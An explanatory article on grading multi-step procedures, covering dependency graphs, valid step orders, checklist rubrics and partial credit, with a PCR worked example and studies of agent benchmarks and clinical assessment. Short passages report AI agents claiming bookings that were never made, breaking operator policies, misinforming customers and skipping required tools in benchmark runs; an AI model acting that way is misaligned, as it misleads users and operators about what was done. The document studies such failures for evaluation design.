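# Scoring multi-step procedures: step order, prerequisites and partial credit

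## What is being scored, and why order matters

A procedure is a set of steps meant to reach a stated goal. Cooking recipes, laboratory protocols and software upgrades are procedures, and so are the steps an AI agent takes to change a customer's flight. Language models now write procedures and increasingly carry them out, so people need ways to score them. This is harder than marking the answer to a factual question because the steps depend on one another. A step can be done correctly and still achieve nothing if something it depends on hasn't happened yet. People who build graders therefore have to decide which step orders to accept and how much credit to give work that stops short of the goal.

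### Three kinds of output

A laboratory protocol is a list of instructions that a person or a robot will follow later, and the grader usually has only the text. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a project that collected 351,000 how-to procedures from the web, separates descriptive procedures, which a model only writes out, from executable ones, where running the steps settles whether they are correct. A descriptive procedure is correct if a competent reader who followed it would reach the goal. In practice, Chang and colleagues look for a critical failure, a fault that by itself keeps the procedure from its goal. In one of their examples, a model gave instructions for selling a share in a jointly owned apartment. The co-owners have 30 days to say they want the share, but the otherwise sensible instructions skipped this wait and went straight from the notice to the sale.

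In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) judge a biology protocol's validity by whether each operation is appropriate and fits the experiment's objective and the surrounding steps. They add that a protocol can differ from the reference without being wrong, because legitimate alternatives exist.

A code change is easier to check, because a computer can run it. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects, passes a change only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking existing ones, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Order can matter when a change has several parts. If one part adds a column to a database and another writes to that column, they work when delivered together, but the second crashes if it is delivered first. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) builds order into its 61 tasks by dividing them into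 stages. The check for a new requirement must fail on the previous stage's reference version, then pass on the current one and every later one.

For an agent, the object to score is the trajectory, the recorded sequence of actions, tool calls and observations in a run. Many graders skip most of it and check only the end state, the condition of the files, database or sample when the procedure ends. They do so with good reason, since, as Anthropic points out, a booking agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

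A run can reach the correct end state and still break rules along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline and a shop. Depending on the model and the setting, 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes had broken a policy, misinformed the customer or committed some similar violation. A language model made most of these judgments, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Some violations are minor. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with a perfect score on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, and counted 449 instances in which the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, against the system's protocol. In another 11 instances, the agent did arithmetic in its text instead of calling the required calculator. Whether such a run counts as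 correct depends on how strictly the operator intends the rule to be followed.

### Prerequisites and valid orders

A prerequisite is a step or condition that must hold before another step can work. Some prerequisites are physical, such as having a dish before pouring a sample into it. Others are rules. A support agent can pay a refund without checking who is asking for it, and the refund will look the same in the database, but the identity check is a prerequisite because the operator requires it. A test of the end state often exposes an unmet physical prerequisite but often misses a broken rule. A prerequisite may also be a condition that requires no action, like the 30 days in the apartment sale.

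Draw each step as a point, and each prerequisite as an arrow from the step that must come first to the step that needs it, and the result is a dependency graph. It can have no loops, since two steps that each waited for the other could never start. (The technical name is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.) The arrows fix the order of some pairs of steps and may leave other pairs free, which is what mathematicians mean by a partial order. A valid order is any sequence of the steps that respects every arrow. Written out, if pos(x) is the place of step x in the sequence, the sequence is valid when

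pos(u) < pos(v) for every arrow u → v.

Every loop-free graph has at least one valid order. It has more than one unless the arrows join all the steps in a single unbroken chain, which is rare in real procedures.

The order in which someone did the work is a poor guide to the order the work requires. In software, developers save their changes as a sequence of commits. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that this sequence records only chronology and suggests dependencies between unrelated changes. Yet when the commits are regrouped by purpose, the reordered patches often fail to compile. Some of the original order was therefore necessary, but it is impossible to tell which parts from the commit dates alone.

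Their benchmark also suggests how dependencies affect mistakes. Models that scored above 80% on isolated tasks in early 2026 reached at most 38.03% when each task built on the model's own earlier code. Early bugs spread along the dependency chains into later tasks, and progress eventually stalled.

### The running example

One small laboratory procedure will make the scoring methods comparable. The goal is to find out whether a sample contains a known DNA fragment. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies the fragment, if it is there, until there is enough of it to see. An electric current then pulls the DNA through a slab of gel, where short pieces travel faster than long ones, so that a visible band at the right distance reveals the fragment. There are seven steps:

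- A: mix the PCR reaction
- B: run the thermal cycler, the machine that heats and cools the mixture so that the copying takes place
- C: cast a stained gel
- D: mix the PCR product with loading dye
- E: load the gel, by putting the mixture into a small well in it
- F: run the current
- G: image the gel

The arrows are A → B, B → D, C → E, D → E, E → F and F → G. Together they fix the order of 18 of the 21 pairs of steps. The other three pairs are C with A, B and D, since C can go anywhere before E. That leaves four valid orders (CABDEFG, ACBDEFG, ABCDEFG and ABDCEFG) out of 7! = 5,040 possible orders. The reference order is ABCDEFG.

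Laboratories do move C. UT Austin's *Polymerase Chain Reaction (PCR)*, a teaching protocol, has students cast the gel during the cycler's run of about three and a half hours. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Agarose Gel Electrophoresis* (2015) allows casting it ahead of time and storing it wrapped at 4 °C. The arrow from D to E is much stricter. The loading dye comes in a glycerol-rich buffer, and Addgene's *Agarose Gel Electrophoresis* explains that the glycerol makes the sample dense enough to settle at the bottom of the well. Without it, the sample diffuses into the surrounding liquid.

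Even this arrow holds only for certain materials. Promega's *Set Up PCR in Less than a Minute with Convenient Master Mixes* advertises PCR mixes already dense enough to load directly, and with one of those, step D is no longer a prerequisite for E. The graph also depends on when the gel is stained. The UT Austin protocol stains it after the current has run, which works just as well but needs a different graph. The example assumes an ordinary mix and a gel with the stain already in it, as in *The Fate and Degradation of Genetically Modified Soybean DNA*, whose methods section goes through steps C to G in this way.

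Four candidate answers will go through every method.

| Candidate | Order | What happens at the bench | Reaches the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless reordering | CABDEFG | The gel sits ready while the PCR runs | Yes |
| Fatal reordering | ABCEDFG | The sample goes in without dye and floats out of the well | No |
| Missing early step | ACDEFG | Nothing copies the fragment, so there is too little of it to see | No |
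| Missing last step | ABCDEF | The bands form and nobody looks at them | No |

The candidates were chosen to be hard to grade. The reordering that ruins the procedure only swaps two neighbouring steps, while the harmless one moves C past two others, so the answer that fails looks closer to the reference than the one that works. The two incomplete candidates each contain six of the seven steps, but imaging the gel fixes ABCDEF in a minute, while fixing ACDEFG means going back to the thermal cycler and repeating almost everything.

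ABCEDFG and ACDEFG both end with an image of an empty lane, which is also what a sample without the fragment would give. A careless reader would take either image for a genuine negative result. The UT Austin protocol guards against this with a positive control, a tube of DNA that is known to amplify. If the control's band is missing too, the run has failed. None of the four candidates has a control, so these two produce a false answer, while ABCDEF produces no answer.

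### Faults a grader has to tell apart

Five faults cover most of what goes wrong.

- Omission: a needed step is absent, like B in ACDEFG.
- Wrong order: the steps are all there, but one comes before something it needs, like E in ABCEDFG.
- Wrong object or quantity: the action is right and the material, amount, time or temperature is wrong. Making the gel with water instead of buffer is an example, and both Addgene and the MIT handout warn against it.
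- Harmful extra step: the procedure would have worked without the addition. The MIT handout suggests flushing air bubbles out of the wells before loading; somebody who flushed them again afterwards would wash the sample away.
- Unmet prerequisite: a condition that a step relies on does not hold, for whatever reason.

The last of these overlaps with omission and wrong order, the two most obvious ways to leave a prerequisite unmet. It needs its own entry because a prerequisite can fail even when every step is present and in order. If the power cuts out during step B, the record is still ABCDEFG, so a grader that compares only the names and order of the steps will miss the failure. The violations in *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs that go wrong without any attacker, include continuing as if a failed step had succeeded, skipping checks before an irreversible operation, and missing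 authorization.

Unmet prerequisites also seem to be hard to spot in text. Shao and colleagues trained a model to find faulty steps in biological protocols and label each as a wrong action, object or parameter, or as a "state" error, their term for an unmet prerequisite. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed faults and false alarms, was 84.57% for wrong actions and 60.00% for state errors. It correctly identified only 49% of the state errors in the test. State errors made up less than a tenth of the faults in its training data, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a reader has to compare a sentence with earlier ones to find an unmet prerequisite, but can often spot a wrong action from the sentence alone.

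Graders differ in how they record faults. *PRISM* (2026), which tested models on writing PCR protocols, marked extra and missing actions separately, to distinguish protocols with unnecessary steps from those with too few. Chang and colleagues also count severe vagueness as a critical failure. Their example is a recipe for glazed nuts that leaves out the cooking times and heat settings, a quantity fault in which the values are missing rather than wrong.

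### Whether it works, and how much of it is good

A score for a procedure can measure either whether the output works or how much of the work the author or agent did well. In the running example, CABDEFG works and the other three do not, but there is no agreed answer for how much of the work in each was done well. ABCDEF presumably deserves a high mark. It is much less clear what mark ACDEFG should get for carefully loading and running a tube in which nothing had been copied.

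In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) scored the same runs on both compliance with a procedure and correctness of the answer. One task asked how many points the drivers over 28 had scored in a particular Formula 1 race, and a 12-item checklist set out how an agent should find the answer. The agent with the highest compliance score, 97 out of 100, got the answer wrong because it picked the wrong drivers. Another agent answered correctly but scored 84 because it added up the points without the required code tool. Over the five tasks written for the study, these two agents had almost the same average compliance, 79.6 and 79.8, but the first solved three tasks and the second solved four. Five tasks are too few to show much about which agent is better, but they are enough to show that neither score can substitute for the other.

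Which one to use depends on what the score is for. A laboratory about to spend reagents on a protocol needs to know whether it works. A developer trying to improve a model learns more from a score that rises as the model gets further. Anthropic's advice draws on both approaches. It recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee, but giving partial credit when a task has several components. Its example, which is similar to ABCDEF, is a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. That agent is clearly better than one that fails immediately.

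A grader can get the first question wrong by passing an output that does not work (a false accept) or failing one that does (a false reject). Even sophisticated graders can produce false rejects. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task on τ²-bench after finding a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better solution than the expected one.

Scoring methods fall into five families. A checklist rubric splits the procedure into criteria that a grader marks as met or unmet, then adds up the results. A dependency graph lets the grader accept every valid order and withhold credit from a step whose prerequisites are missing. Trajectory matching measures how closely a run agrees with one or more reference sequences. Execution-based checking runs the output in software, a simulator or a laboratory and tests the result. Finally, a judge, either a person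 or a language model, can read the output and score it, which is often the only option for a protocol that nobody will try out before grading.

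## Writing down which steps depend on which

Most procedures are written as numbered lists, which put the steps in a fixed order whether or not the order matters. Before a grader can use a dependency graph, somebody has to work out which parts of that order are necessary. This takes a few minutes for seven familiar steps but much more effort for a long protocol or hundreds of code changes, and any mistakes will affect the scores.

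### From a numbered list to arrows

Two questions apply to each pair of steps: what does the later one use or rely on, and would the procedure still reach its goal if the later one went first? *CaT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well language models understand recipes, covers both in its definition. One step must come before another if its effects satisfy a precondition of the later step, or if the later step adds to or modifies those effects on the way to the goal.

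In the PCR example, loading the gel (E) requires the dyed sample from D and the gel from C, so we draw the arrows D → E and C → E. It also requires the PCR to have run, but the path B → D → E already shows that, so an arrow from B to E would be redundant. Two steps can go in either order when no path of arrows leads from one to the other.

The swap question can mislead when the steps are far apart. Exchanging A and C in ABCDEFG gives CBADEFG, which fails only because A now comes after B. C does not depend on A if any workable order puts C before A, and CABDEFG does.

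Checking only neighbouring steps avoids this trap but misses arrows that jump over a step. A prompt in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps* (2025) asks a model to check each adjacent pair of steps in a recipe and answer "no" (the order doesn't matter) if any pair can be swapped. On ABCDEFG, the neighbour test would find four of the six arrows and miss B → D and C → E. The overall answer would be "no", although 18 of the 21 pairs have a fixed order. Such arrows are common in real protocols. *Learning Latent Structures for Cross Action Phrase Relations in Wet Lab Protocols* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2021) analysed 90 protocols and found that 21.6% of linked actions were not consecutive and about 1% were at least eight actions apart.

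A 30-step protocol has 435 pairs of steps, so checking each pair for a dependency is tedious. It is usually quicker to list everything each step needs and trace each item back to the step that supplies it.

### Kinds of dependency

In laboratory work, most arrows follow a material from one state to the next. Kulkarni and colleagues call their version a material state transfer graph because it links each action to the later actions that use its product. The text often leaves the material unnamed, as in "Dilute 5x buffer to 1x. Store in a tube", where the second instruction omits the diluted solution. About 88% of the links in the 90 protocols involved something unnamed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present *LabCompiler*, a system that repairs protocols and turns them into instructions for people and machines. They test it partly by deleting steps that set up a state for a later step. In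 one example they delete the quenching step that should come before the washing of labelled cells, and the washing instruction still reads well without it.

Other arrows show that a step needs information from an earlier one. An agent can't change a booking before it has looked up the booking number, and a technician can't work out a dilution before measuring the concentration. An annotator who traces only materials will miss these arrows, because nothing physical passes between the steps.

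Some steps must come before others because a rule requires it, as with an identity check before a refund. If the goal is only that the money arrives, asking whether the two steps can be swapped gives the wrong answer, because the money arrives in either order. The annotator has to include the rule in the goal before asking the question.

An arrow shows which step comes first, but not how much time must pass between steps. In the apartment sale, an arrow from the notice to the sale would allow a sale the next morning. The 30 days have to be added as a separate step or written on the arrow as a minimum delay. Kulkarni and colleagues have a separate "Overlaps" link for actions that have to run at the same time, because "before" and "after" don't describe them.

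Finally, some steps apply only in certain circumstances. Adding loading dye is a prerequisite only with an ordinary PCR mix, and a company might require a manager's approval only for refunds above some amount. The annotator should record the circumstance beside the step, and the grader should check whether it applies before scoring. Otherwise the grader will mark an answer down for omitting a step that wasn't required.

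### What one wrong arrow does

Suppose an annotator sees that, in the reference order, the gel is cast after the thermal cycler has run, and so draws the arrow B → C. Only two of the four valid orders are still accepted, ABCDEFG and ABDCEFG. The harmless reordering, CABDEFG, puts C before B, so the grader fails it, which is a false reject.

Suppose the graph is right except that D → E is missing. The remaining arrows form two separate chains, A → B → D and C → E → F → G, and the grader accepts any interleaving of the two. There are 35 interleavings, and only four of them work. The other 31 include both the fatal reordering ABCEDFG and CEFGABD, in which the gel is loaded, run and imaged before the PCR reaction is mixed.

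Missing and needless arrows need different checks. A missing arrow lets the graph allow absurd orders, so an expert who reads a sample of the allowed orders has a good chance of spotting it. This check won't reveal a needless arrow, because the orders that remain all work. To find one, the graph's author can collect orders that competent people actually use and see whether the graph rejects any.

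### Where the arrows come from

Expert annotation is the most obvious source of dependencies, but it is slow. Tamari, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Process-Level Representation of Scientific Protocols with Interactive Annotation*, had annotators retype protocols as commands to a simulated laboratory, which tracked the materials and flagged operations that lacked an input. The resulting Process Execution Graphs cover 279 protocols. An average protocol of 13 sentences took about 53 minutes to annotate. On the 44 protocols that two people annotated, overall agreement was 85 out of 100, but it fell to 73 for objects that take part in several operations. A grader should be careful with the order arrows in these graphs, because the simulator draws them from the sequence in which the annotator typed the commands. They record one order that works, which may not be the only one.

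Kulkarni and colleagues revised their guidelines over eight rounds before their seven annotators reached 78% agreement, after correcting for chance. Experts can also divide the same work differently from software. For one release of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Deng and colleagues compared a graph drawn by people with one derived automatically from the code. The people grouped changes by what the release was meant to achieve, while the automatic graph was based on technical links, covered fewer changes and tended to split goals that spanned several modules.

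Both laboratory projects trained models to draw the graphs from text, with modest results. The best model from Tamari and colleagues had an F1 score of 61.8% on the order of operations, and a model given the operations and materials already marked scored 76.3%. Kulkarni and colleagues reached 54.5% on links between actions, about twice the score of earlier systems. Their graphs also include "Enables" links, where one action makes another possible. All three systems they tested scored zero on "Enables" links between actions in different sentences.

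Newer language models do better, at least on a related task. In *MatPROV*, Tsuruta and Kumagai (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to extract graphs of how researchers make materials. Its F1 score for steps, materials and the links between them was 0.77 without an example and 0.84 with one well-chosen example. The test had only 37 procedures, and a single expert wrote the answer key, so we don't know how far a second expert would have agreed. Of the 2,367 graphs in the full collection, 98.1% were properly connected and free of loops. This check is worth doing because it is easy to run, but it can fail to catch a missing link, since the PCR graph without D → E is free of loops too.

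Records of past work are plentiful, but some of the order in them is necessary and some is only habit. *StepBench* (2026) shuffles the steps of 6,885 procedures and has a model restore the original sequence. Putting the gel first in the PCR example would depart from that sequence but would not show that the model had misunderstood the procedure.

### Recovering dependencies between code changes

Software provides better evidence of dependencies than a protocol does, because a program can check which parts of the code each change touches. *WEAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how far this evidence can be used. Its system builds multi-part coding tasks from pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers submit for review, and uses the dependency graph to limit credit for work whose prerequisites are incomplete.

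For each pull request, WEAVE lists the functions, settings, declarations and external packages that it changes. It then measures the overlap between two requests p and q:

s(p, q) = (total weight of the items both change) ÷ (total weight of the items either changes)

The weight of an item is log((N + 1)/(n + 1)) + 1, where N is the number of pull requests in the project and n is the number that touch the item. A function that only two requests touch therefore counts for much more than a settings file that everybody edits. If two requests overlap enough, WEAVE draws an arrow from the one merged first to the one merged later.

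To check the arrows, three experts labelled candidate pairs from 30 projects with 1,198 pull requests as dependency, same task but independent, loosely related, or unrelated. A senior annotator settled disagreements, which left 219 true dependencies. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.791. That is good agreement, but the experts still sometimes disagreed about whether one change needed the other.

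WEAVE recovered 84.5% of the 219 dependencies, and 38% of its 50 highest-scoring arrows were correct. These two figures describe lists of very different lengths. The first counts everything WEAVE proposed, up to three arrows per pull request, or as many as 3,594 in total. If the list was that long, only about 5% of it was correct. The shorter lists are cleaner but contain few of the dependencies:

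| Arrows kept | Correct | Share of the 219 dependencies found |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 7 (70%) | 3% |
| Top 20 | 10 (50%) | 5% |
| Top 50 | 19 (38%) | 9% |
| Top 100 | 29 (29%) | 13% |

The simpler methods that Li, Xu and colleagues compared did worse. Linking requests merged within 30 days of each other found 73.1% of the dependencies, but only one of its top 50 arrows was correct. Following developers' explicit references, such as "depends on", found 12.8%.

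A scorer that used WEAVE's top 50 arrows without review would enforce 31 dependencies that the experts did not recognise, and could therefore withhold credit from working code. Using the full list would add more such dependencies and still miss 34 real ones. Even if each arrow has an 84.5% chance of being found, independently of the others, a graph that needs six arrows will have all of them only 36% of the time.

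One problem is that overlap shows whether two changes are related, but not whether one depends on the other. Two requests that edit the same function may well belong to the same task and still work in either order, and the merge date shows only which came first. A ranking by overlap is more useful as a list of possible dependencies for a person to check.

Running the code can settle many of the doubtful cases. WEAVE removes one change at a time from the finished program and reruns the tests to find out which change each test belongs to. The same method can test an arrow between two changes. If removing the older change breaks the tests for the newer one, the dependency is probably real. This is expensive to do with a protocol, so an expert or a model has to judge the arrows instead.

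### Whether models can tell necessary order from habit

Language models have tended to report dependencies that don't exist. Lal and colleagues used 57 recipes with human-drawn dependency graphs to ask models 2,840 questions of the form "Must step 8 happen before step 10?" Half the questions were about dependent steps. GPT-4o, answering without an explanation, correctly identified 92% of the dependent pairs but only 19% of the independent ones. Most models did better when asked to explain their answers, and the best of the nine main models reached an F1 score of 0.73, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, released shortly before publication, reached 0.80 and showed the same bias, though less strongly.

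*ISO-Bench* (Sadana, Lal and Zhou, 2025), the newest comparable study, showed models a picture of one step and the text of several others. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.62, against 0.98 for people. Several other models again called too many pairs dependent, but o3 did equally well on dependent and independent pairs. All the models in the two studies have since had successors, so the scores are out of date. The bias is still worth testing for, because someone who builds a grader and lets a model draw the arrows could end up with many false dependencies like B → C.

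Lal and colleagues also used two checks that can be applied to a model annotator. They asked about each pair of steps twice, once with "before" and once with "after", and even the most consistent of the nine models changed its answer more than 20% of the time. They also swapped independent steps in the recipe and repeated the question, to see whether the model was just following the printed order. In a sample of 50 wrong answers from GPT-4o, 40% came from missing a dependency that ran through an intermediate step. Asking the model only for direct dependencies and using a program to work out the indirect ones is therefore safer.

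### Recording alternative routes

A step requires every step with an arrow into it, so E needs both C and D. A plain dependency graph can't express "or", so it can't show alternative routes. For example, a laboratory that stains its gel after running the current uses a plain gel in place of C and adds a staining step between F and G. The simplest solution is to draw a second graph and accept an answer that is valid under either. An answer that uses a plain gel and never stains it still fails both. Separate graphs work well for two or three routes, but three independent choices with two options each require eight graphs.

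The other solution is to record the condition each step needs rather than the step that usually supplies it. For example, loading the gel requires a sample that will sink. Adding dye supplies that condition, and so does starting with a dense PCR mix. An order is valid if, for every condition a step needs, something earlier supplies it and nothing in between removes it. This takes longer to write, but it also catches the harmful extra step of flushing the wells after loading.

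When nobody can list the routes in advance, an annotator can draw a graph of each output separately. *DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematical solutions. The graph links each step to the earlier steps it follows from, and any order of the steps leading to the answer is acceptable. A solution counts as perfect if the answer is right and every step before the answer is used by a later step.

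That approach is riskier for procedures. In ABCEDFG, D comes after the loading step, so the graph cannot list D as a prerequisite for loading and shows no step out of order. The only sign of the fault is that no later step uses D. ACDEFG lacks even that sign, because the graph can list A as the source for D and every step has a use. Nothing in the graph shows that the thermal cycler never ran. Catching that omission requires a list of required conditions that somebody wrote before seeing the answer.

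## Scoring with a checklist of steps

A checklist does without the dependency graph, and the grader judges each criterion without regard to the others. The score is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the weight of all of them:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. Some rubrics also include faults, with negative weights. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software toolkit for grading with rubrics, subtracts these penalties from the numerator, leaves them out of the denominator, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Adding up criteria as if none depended on another is called flat scoring.

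For the PCR example, the obvious checklist has one criterion per step, all with equal weight.

| Candidate | Criteria met | Score | Reaches the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless reordering, CABDEFG | 7 of 7 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Fatal reordering, ABCEDFG | 7 of 7 | 1.00 | No |
| Missing early step, ACDEFG | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | No |
| Missing last step, ABCDEF | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | No |

The fatal reordering gets full marks because it contains all seven steps, and so would any other ordering of them. Changing the weights doesn't help, since an answer that meets every criterion always scores 1.00. Weights can separate the two omissions, however. If running the thermal cycler counts three times as much as any other step, ACDEFG, which omits that step, falls to 0.67 and ABCDEF rises to 0.89. The author then has to decide in advance how bad it is to leave out each step.

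### Grouping the criteria into a tree

Long tasks can need hundreds of criteria, which are easier to write and check as a tree. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses trees to score AI agents that try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each tree starts from a general requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, and divides it into smaller ones until an expert could check each in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves. A judge passes or fails each leaf, and each branch then gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, up to the top of the tree.

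The result is still a flat score, in which a leaf's weight is the product of its shares at each level of the tree. A leaf with half the weight of its group, in a group with a third of the total, counts for a sixth. Grouping can therefore change the weights without anyone intending it. For example, the PCR tree could have three equal branches: copying the DNA (A and B), making the gel (C), and running and reading it (D to G). Casting the gel would then count for a third of the score and imaging it for a twelfth, only because C has a branch to itself. ACDEFG would score 0.83, ABCDEF would score 0.92, and both reorderings would still score 1.00.

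Each leaf in the benchmark tests whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. Matching results would be enough to show that a replication succeeded, but Starace and colleagues added the other two kinds of leaf so that agents could earn partial credit. They do require every submission to include a script that launches its code. Without one, a submission gets zero on every leaf about running or results.

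In early 2025, the best agent in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, a cheaper version that checks only whether the code looks correct and never runs it. In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reported Code-Dev scores of 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. These scores should be compared with o1's 43.4%, but only loosely, because Qwen used a different judge and agent setup. Models now write nearly all the code the rubrics require. High Code-Dev scores are weaker evidence that the code runs and reproduces the papers' results, since o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48.

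### Judging one criterion at a time

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is the newest checklist benchmark for laboratory work. It comes from Benchling, which makes software that biologists use to record experiments. The team built 149 tasks from 96 published protocols that scientists had adapted for their own experiments. They compared each published protocol with the scientist's version and turned the differences into questions with weighted rubrics. At least two scientists with PhDs reviewed each task, and the team kept only tasks rated highly for relevance, scientific soundness, rubric accuracy and overall quality. Only 14 tasks mainly require a model to specify or adapt a procedure. In the largest group, which has 38 tasks, a model must audit a plan, which includes finding steps that are missing or out of order.

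A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, receives each criterion separately and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. The final score is the weighted points earned divided by the weighted points available:

score = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ 2(w₁ + … + wₙ)

An answer that half-meets every criterion scores 50%, the same as one that fully meets criteria worth half the total weight and misses the rest.

Nine models attempted every task ten times. Claude Opus 5 averaged 59.2%, and the others ranged from 34.1% to 47.1%. Opus 5's average rose to 75.3% when only its best attempt at each task counted. Formatting errors partly explain some of the low averages, because an answer in the wrong format scored zero. This happened in 12.1% of GLM 5.2's attempts. Its valid answers averaged about 42%, compared with its official score of 36.9%.

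The experts reviewed the questions and rubrics, but not the grades, so the study doesn't measure how often the grader agrees with a scientist. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks, it gave the same mark as the original grading model 81.2% of the time and was almost never more than one point away. It also gave higher marks overall, especially to its own answers, whose average rose from 0.550 to 0.656. The agreement between models shows that the marks are fairly stable, but both models could be making the same mistakes.

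The main reason to present criteria separately is to stop one judgment from affecting another. A grader who has just found a serious mistake may mark down unrelated criteria too, and a well-written answer may get credit it hasn't earned. Separate judgments also make it possible to find the criteria on which graders disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade AI-written research reports against 931 criteria. The models disagreed on 27.9% of the judgments about critical analysis, but only 14–15% of those about listing items or covering them in depth.

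A checklist of steps doesn't cover the relations between them. ABCEDFG includes both loading the gel and mixing the PCR product with dye, but in the wrong order, so the sample floats away. A strict judge might refuse credit for the loading while another might give it, and both would be following the instructions. A rubric can include explicit questions about relations, and Sivakumar and colleagues wrote criteria about how a change affects later steps. But the total still treats each criterion as independent, so an answer can lose the points for a fatal flaw and keep the points for all the later steps that the flaw made useless.

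### High scores for unsafe work

Medical educators have long used checklists to assess procedures, often alongside a global rating, which is an expert's judgment of the whole performance. *Comparing the use of global rating scale with checklists* (Ma, Zalunardo and colleagues, 2011) tested both methods on 34 first-year residents. Each resident inserted a central venous catheter (a tube that goes into a large vein) on a simulator. Two trained evaluators scored the videos with a 10-item checklist, a 21-item checklist and a global rating scale.

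Of the 13 residents judged not competent, 11 had scored at least 80% on the checklists, though the study's table of pass marks implies 10. Five of the 11 had seriously breached sterility, four had lost control of the guidewire that steers the catheter into place, and two had made more than six attempts.

Missing items don't fully explain this. The 21-item checklist includes both "Maintain sterile technique" and "Never let go of the guidewire", but each is only one item, so a resident who breached sterility and did everything else correctly would score 95%. Raising the pass mark to 90% would have failed seven of the 13, but also four of the 21 competent residents on the shorter checklist and five on the longer one. Low scores were much more informative, because the evaluators judged everyone who scored below 80% not competent.

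The global rating is an imperfect standard, since the two evaluators agreed only moderately on who was competent (kappa 0.52). *Diagnosing Technical Competence in Six Bedside Procedures* (Walzak, Bacchus and colleagues, 2015), a larger study using 218 videos of 47 residents, reported much better agreement, at 0.84 to 1.00. Its checklists ranked performances fairly well, with a randomly chosen competent performance having an 84% to 93% chance of scoring above an incompetent one, depending on the procedure. But at the usual pass marks, too many incompetent performances still passed. Raters most often failed someone for a clinically significant error.

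Other studies have had mixed results. In *Comparison of Two Simulated Procedural Assessment Formats in Attending Emergency Physicians*, doctors who did well on the checklists also received better global ratings. In *Validation of the imperial college surgical assessment device for spinal anesthesia*, checklist scores did not separate novices from experts, but measurements of their hand movements did. The novices had watched a video of the procedure beforehand, which may have helped them complete most of the listed actions. A language model trained on thousands of protocols may have a similar advantage, because it can name the usual steps without putting them in a workable order.

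Many clinical checklists also leave out important items. *Measuring competence in central venous catheterization* (Ma, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 25 tools for assessing the catheter procedure. Seven had no item on safety, and four had none on infection control. Some tools had a narrow purpose, such as recording infection risks, so not every gap was an oversight. An earlier, wider review found the same problem in checklists for other procedures. The summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *Checklists for assessment and certification of clinical procedural skills omit essential competencies*, gives handwashing as an example of a missing step.

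Listing serious errors instead of steps, or giving those errors more weight, may not be enough to fix a checklist. In a thesis on the same catheter procedure, *An Examination of the Impact of Simulation and Multimedia Instruction*, Lord (2017) found that global rating scales outperformed both ordinary checklists and tools based on critical errors.

### Counting one fault several times

A fault can also count for too much if several criteria describe the same step. Suppose a rubric for the PCR example replaces "runs the thermal cycler" with three criteria: "runs the thermal cycler", "amplifies the DNA" and "completes the PCR before running the gel". ACDEFG fails all three and scores 6 out of 9, or 0.67, while ABCDEF scores 0.89. ACDEFG scores lower only because the rubric has more criteria for the step it omits, so the ranking is an accident, even though it looks sensible. If the rubric instead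 had three criteria for imaging the gel and one for running the thermal cycler, the scores would be reversed.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) say in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that rubrics written by language models often have overlapping criteria. They had GPT-4o choose the better answer in each of 350 pairs. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% with one it had written from the question alone. They attribute the drop to generic criteria that add noise, so overlap is at most part of the cause.

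Their analysis also shows why adding similar criteria achieves so little. They derive an upper limit on the chance of choosing the wrong answer, which falls as this ratio rises:

(combined signal of the criteria)² ÷ (combined variance of their errors)

If n criteria have equal weight and are equally informative, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the ratio of signal variance to error variance in their total score is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) times that of a single criterion. Seven criteria with uncorrelated errors therefore have seven times the ratio of one criterion. With a correlation of 0.5, they have only 1.75 times the ratio, and adding more criteria can never raise it to twice that of one.

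To improve the rubrics, Shen and colleagues show the model eight sample answers and have it split any criterion met by more than two of the answers. They delete criteria that overlap with others or favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. Finally, they adjust the weights so that correlated criteria don't dominate. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73.3%, but it reached 70.0% with the improved criteria and equal weights, so the weighting made a fairly small difference.

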